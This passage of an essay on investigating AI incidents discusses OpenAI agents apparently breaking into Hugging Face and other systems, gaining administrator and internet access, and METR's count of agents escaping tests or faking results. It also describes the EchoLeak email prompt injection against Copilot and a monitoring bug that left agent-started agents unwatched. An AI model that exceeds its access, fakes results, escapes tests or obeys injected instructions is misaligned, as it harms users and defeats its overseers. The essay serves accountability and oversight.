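News reports often called OpenAI's agents "rogue", the word Grok's replies had used for an xAI employee. The word suggests that one bad actor broke away from an otherwise sound organization. Marcus rejects it, arguing that the agents "do what they are programmed to do" and that OpenAI should replace its management. In August, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed breaches by their models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a milder version of this view from many experts, who thought the incidents raised questions about the two companies' practices.

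OpenAI's findings support part of this criticism. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT customers, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by as much as a factor of 100. People had decided to run the original tests without those protections because safeguards can hide how capable a model is. That reason applies less well to the missing monitors, which could have watched the agents without interfering.

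However, Marcus's description of the agents is too simple. OpenAI trained them by rewarding success rather than programming them to attack Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that this training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their surroundings. OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. To prevent another attack, managers need to understand why most agents on the board took part and a few did not, and replacing the managers would not explain this.

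The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. Because the incidents involved several companies, they are hard to attribute to one company's managers, although the companies may all be in the habit of rushing tests.

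Model behavior can be one cause of an incident without excusing the people in charge. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for a machine. Calling an agent "rogue" can instead shift blame from people to the machine if investigators don't ask who chose the training rewards, turned off the safeguards or let the test continue.

OpenAI treated its main model somewhat like a dismissed employee. By July 23 it had shut down nearly all work with that family of models and locked them away, and two days later it stopped training and running the model. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had powered most of the agents involved. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. If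 OpenAI had changed nothing else, a replacement model would have faced the same conditions as the old one, like a new banker at Wells Fargo.

OpenAI changed those conditions, but not enough to prevent a repeat. In November, it reported that another research model had gained limited internet access in September, about two months after the main model from July was locked away. This time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

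## What AI developers should do after an incident

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI decided what to investigate, which outsiders to invite and how much to publish. New laws in the United States and Europe require developers to report some incidents but leave most of these decisions to the company.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes losing control of a model if this injures or kills someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and indicates a materially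 greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it is debatable whether it qualified.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect in January 2027. The RAISE Act gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. From 2028, SB 315 will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. Such an audit could show that a company ignored its own published procedures, but it might not explain why an incident happened.

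The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures. A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes a draft of the code that called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". The final version kept the root cause analysis, which concentrates on what the model produced and what contributed to that. A company could probably meet this requirement by describing a faulty system prompt, without explaining why nobody had reviewed the prompt.

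### Whom the law protects

SB 53 also protects whistleblowing by employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the public, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI explains in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that the law does not protect disclosures to the press or private organizations, and he thinks it probably shouldn't.

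The table shows what this means for an employee whom SB 53 covers.

| What she does | Protection in California |
|---|---|
| Reports a serious danger to the attorney general or a responsible manager | Yes |
| Reports the same danger to a journalist or a private safety group | No |
| Tells a responsible manager about her own dangerous mistake | For the report, perhaps, but not for the mistake |

SB 53's protection doesn't depend on who caused the danger, so someone who reports her own mistake may qualify if the danger is serious enough. But her employer can still dismiss her for the mistake if it can show that it would have done so without the report. New York's general whistleblower law and the EU's whistleblower directive also protect people who report wrongdoing, but don't excuse the reporter's own part in it. None of the three offers anything like the waiver American pilots can earn by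 reporting an error to NASA. AI developers that want their staff to report their own mistakes will have to offer similar protection themselves.

### Separate the investigation from discipline

Aviation authorities try to separate finding causes from finding someone to punish. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation, and in the United States pilots report their errors to NASA rather than to the regulator that can punish them.

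In an AI laboratory, one team would find out what happened and another would deal with any misconduct. The investigators would not hand over their interview notes, so the second team would have to build any case from other evidence, such as the record of who changed which file. The investigators would make an exception for crimes and sabotage, which they would refer immediately, as NASA does.

Separating the investigation from discipline can protect what the person who made the bad change tells investigators, even in a small laboratory where everyone will know who she is. Investigators need her account of what she saw, expected and assumed because the logs don't contain it. Danish aviation reports rose after a similar reform, which suggests that people do become more forthcoming, though Denmark changed several rules at once.

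A candid account can also help people who sue the company. Their lawyers can demand internal documents, and a sentence in the review such as "we knew that nobody was checking these edits" could decide the case. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from reporting fully. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, but many let them use the analysis that led to it. A company can conduct the review through its lawyers to keep it confidential, but then the engineers who need the findings may never read them.

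Candor can still pay. In purely financial terms, a frank review is worth writing if:

fall in the chance of a repeat × cost of a repeat > rise in the chance of losing in court × damages

Suppose the review raises the chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit from 50% to 60%, which costs the company $2 million on average. It also lowers the chance of a repeat from 10% to 5%. If a repeat would cost the company $50 million, the review saves $2.5 million and is worth writing. If a repeat would cost only $25 million, it saves $1.25 million and the company does better to stay vague. (These numbers are invented.)

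When a company decides how candidly to analyze an incident, it leaves out any harm to users that it never has to pay for, so it will sometimes choose vagueness when candor would be better for the public. This gives lawmakers a reason to protect the analysis from use in lawsuits. Congress did something like this for hospitals in 2005, when it shielded material they prepare for registered patient safety organizations, though injured patients can still obtain the medical records. A similar law for AI could shield interviews and conclusions while leaving logs, emails and edit histories open to plaintiffs.

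### What investigators should look for

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an AI agent's failure into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and its system prompt. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information it encounters. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. (The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.)

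"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" sorts the causes of incidents into system, contextual and cognitive factors, and applies this framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The system factor was that the software around the model failed to filter the instructions, and the contextual factor was the malicious email in the inbox. Copilot may also have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, which would be a cognitive error, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories don't establish which happened, and the two explanations could require different repairs.

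To settle such questions, investigators need the agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, a history of changes to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. Some of these records may be deleted quickly. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. OpenAI's staff noticed the first warning sign about eight weeks before the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a 30-day limit on internal test records would have erased the earliest evidence. A developer should therefore stop routine deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

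METR proposed a more ambitious inquiry in July 2026. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behavior to particular training runs, which The Decoder explains could involve removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. They would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes. OpenAI excluded that question from METR's own investigation.

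A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry. That seems right, provided the company commits to a date for publishing the rest.

Both proposals focus on the agent. Ezell and colleagues borrow from a method of classifying aviation accidents that includes poor supervision and organizational influences, but their three categories have no obvious place for a manager who refuses to delay a test. A developer that followed their framework could explain why an agent broke out of a test without explaining why the test kept running. Developers should add a fourth category for managers' decisions.

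### Decide in advance what counts as misconduct

Hospitals' just culture questions, which draw on James Reason and David Marx, would need some changes for a laboratory:

1. Did a written rule cover what the person did, and did she know about it?
2. Could she have followed it and still done her job on time?
3. Did the software let her break it without a warning?
4. Would colleagues in the same position have done the same?

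A panel from outside the person's chain of command would answer questions about their conduct, using a file that leaves out how much harm resulted. Otherwise, its members might judge the outcome instead of the decision, as football boards tend to do. They would also have to avoid holding the person to rules written after the incident. For example, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June, the company had not yet adopted its rule about when to stop one.

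People may apply the same written test differently. In the Spanish study of unsafe care, fewer than half of people's classifications matched the researchers'. The people with the most power also usually choose the panel. But without a test, one angry executive may decide alone on the day the incident becomes news. The panel's members could each classify the case before discussing it, and apply the more lenient category if they still disagreed. The company could then share the decisions with its staff, without names. Over time, employees would learn what the rules mean in practice, which they rarely learn from a policy document alone.

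### Protect reporters and investigators, within limits

A laboratory could promise not to penalize anyone who reports their own error within, say, 24 hours of noticing it. Like the aviation regulator's waiver, the promise would not cover deliberate violations, crimes or people with a recent violation on their record.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) describes a case where such a promise might have mattered. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. OpenAI says all three broke clear policies. A self-reporting rule would have required OpenAI to tell her what she had done beyond the accident she reported.

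People who investigate incidents need a different kind of protection, because sharing sensitive information is part of their work. The company could give each of them a written list of what they may share with which outside group, and name someone who must answer questions about borderline material within a day. The company could not fire anyone for following the list or the answer, but anyone who shared more than these allowed would still risk being fired.

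But protecting people from penalties can also protect the negligent. Under a carelessly written policy, an engineer who publishes changes without reading them would never be penalized as long as she promptly reported each failure, and her colleagues would have to repair the damage. Robert Wachter's complaint about doctors who don't wash their hands also applies to her.

The company should protect an employee who reports her own error while keeping control over her work. It could remove her access to live systems, on full pay, while it checks whether she can do the job safely. It could also review anyone who makes several similar errors, whether or not they reported them. Some careless people would still escape a penalty, and the company has to decide whether the information it gets from reports is worth that.

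Protecting staff from punishment may not be necessary for uncovering many errors in an AI laboratory, because the software already records who changed what. Protection matters more when only one person has the information. For example, a researcher may have seen an alarming transcript in May and said nothing because she assumed it was harmless. No log records what she understood, so if she fears punishment, she has a strong reason not to mention it after an incident in August.

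### Keep dismissals off the list of repairs

After an incident, an AI developer could list repairs in the incident report and record decisions about staff in a separate file. Each repair would have to be one that would have stopped an equally competent person from making the same mistake. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board came close to proposing this norm when it warned NASA not to rely on personnel changes alone.

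Wells Fargo's auditors rated the bank's detection of sales misconduct as effective partly because the bank dismissed offenders. If they could not have used dismissals as evidence that the problem was under control, they would have needed other evidence, and the sales targets would have been harder to ignore. The study of technology chiefs found no clear fall in data breaches after companies replaced them, though it was too imprecise to rule one out.

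Sometimes, though, the person is the problem. Football clubs that dismissed a manager after playing badly improved more than similar clubs that kept theirs, and companies with weak accounting controls sometimes needed a finance chief who understood accounting. If a laboratory's head of safety ignores every warning, replacing that person may be the most urgent fix.

This objection justifies changing the norm, because a complete ban on listing dismissals would force some companies to leave the main cause out of their own reports. A better rule would let a company list a dismissal only if it gives evidence that the person's conduct or lack of ability was a cause, and lists a change that will bind the successor. For the head of safety, that change might be giving his staff the right to take warnings directly to the board.

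### Examine executives' decisions too

Investigators of the *Columbia* disaster looked at budgets and schedules as well as the engineers' decisions. An AI developer could do the same by starting its timeline with the decisions that shaped the work, such as a launch date or a cut in staff. Its investigators would ask the executive who set the date what she knew, what she expected and what alternatives she rejected. They should report to independent directors, since an investigator whose boss made the decision has a reason not to examine it.

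An inquiry into the Uber crash that began with the safety driver's phone use could have missed the company's decision to put her in the car alone. For follow-up after an investigation, Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to outside assessors' findings, and to take serious unresolved concerns to the board.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, requires banks to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine her or ban her from such work, but they have to show that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

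Two cases show how regulators can penalize individual executives. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticized a senior hire. The fine showed executives that they could be punished for trying to identify whistleblowers. In 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, which left many unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready. Regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million, so they penalized both the bank and the manager.

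The evidence that the regime prevents failures is weak. In a 2020 review by one of the regulators, most of the firms surveyed thought it had improved behavior, but they were describing themselves to the body that supervises them. The regime also applied to all British banks at once, so there are no similar British banks without it for comparison. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure, too late to affect TSB's repairs.

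Personal penalties could also make executives more secretive. An executive who might be fined for ignoring a warning may prefer not to receive it in writing. The British standard reduces this problem because executives can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable steps, which requires records. It also assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong, when nobody yet knows whom the assignment will hurt. As an easy first step, an AI developer could publish a statement of who can stop a test, who can approve a restart and who sets the launch date. This would help investigators even if no regulator ever fined anyone.

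### Let outsiders in, and let them publish

Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators would have much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months, and serious incidents would prompt separate investigations. Evaluators who already know the systems could start such an investigation sooner.

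An early trial suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses before they lead to an incident. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the agents it uses internally. The employee found that agents started by other agents had gone unmonitored because of a bug, and that changing one setting could disguise where an agent's activity came from.

That fall, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced larger arrangements. The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI.

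| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data and records, and approved staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
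| Disclosure of redactions | METR can reveal that they happened and whether they mattered | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It presents independent evaluators as a way around this, since they can see the evidence and publish their reasoning. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that the company can't block METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company can still make redactions.

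In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was withheld but cannot check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

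OpenAI's terms are tighter in other ways. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four outside groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

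*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This protects OpenAI against rumor, but it would be a poor rule for an incident investigation. If an engineer told investigators that an executive had refused to stop a test, the executive's company would decide whether they could publish it, unless they had independent evidence, such as an email.

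Some secrecy is necessary because an investigator might learn how a rival could copy a model, or how an attacker could escape from a test that the company has not yet repaired. Charnock and colleagues suggest having evaluators work on site, limiting what they can take away, vetting them, and temporarily barring them from certain later jobs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw someone could exploit, as long as it has an end date.

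Companies may overstate how much of an incident report needs to stay secret. Training methods and unrepaired flaws can be valuable to outsiders, but a record that staff sent a warning on a certain day and a manager decided to continue is mostly just embarrassing. A fair agreement would let the company redact technical secrets but not the sequence of warnings and decisions. A third party with permission to see the material could settle disagreements about redactions.

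Giving assessors access does not guarantee that anyone will act on what they find. Charnock and colleagues compare embedded assessors with the inspectors who work inside banks. However, federal examiners were present at Wells Fargo during the years of false accounts, and their agency later admitted that it had missed chances to intervene. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas AI assessors depend on voluntary promises, including a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". AI assessors can publish their findings, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners.

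### The health chatbot again

Suppose the health chatbot company had adopted these norms before its engineer's Friday edit removed the drug warnings and put several users in hospital. Even if SB 53 covered the company, it would probably not require a report, because nobody lost control of a model and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe, so the company would have to decide for itself what to do.

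The company restores the old instructions, warns users and stops deleting conversation logs. The chief executive does not dismiss anyone that day. The engineer writes down what she was trying to do and what she checked, and the company promises not to use her account to discipline her. An investigator who reports to an independent director compares her account with the edit history. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the missing warnings are a system factor, and users' questions about mixing drugs are part of the context. The investigator also records which managers chose not to require a second approval and which set the Friday deadline.

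Meanwhile, a panel that does not know how many people went to hospital considers her conduct, without seeing her protected account. Its decision depends on what the other evidence shows:

| Evidence | Response to the engineer | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggests that she noticed the warnings were gone | No penalty | Require a second approval and test every edit for drug warnings |
| A message to a colleague shows that she noticed but expected few such questions | Coaching, and a period without the right to publish edits | The same |
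| She switched off a mandatory safety test | Probably dismissal | The same, and stop any one person from switching off the test |

The investigator learns that the head of product rejected a review rule in the spring because it would slow releases. His decision may have been defensible if nobody had told him that an edit could remove medical warnings. If the engineers had told him, the panel should ask the same four questions about him, and the directors should decide whether he keeps control of releases.

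An outside pharmacist and a software evaluator then read the logs, interview staff without seeking approval for each person, and publish a report. The company can redact patients' details and any flaw it has not yet fixed, but not the rejected review rule. Three months later, the evaluator returns and tries to publish an edit without a second approval. If the edit goes live, the company has not made the repair, regardless of which staff have left.
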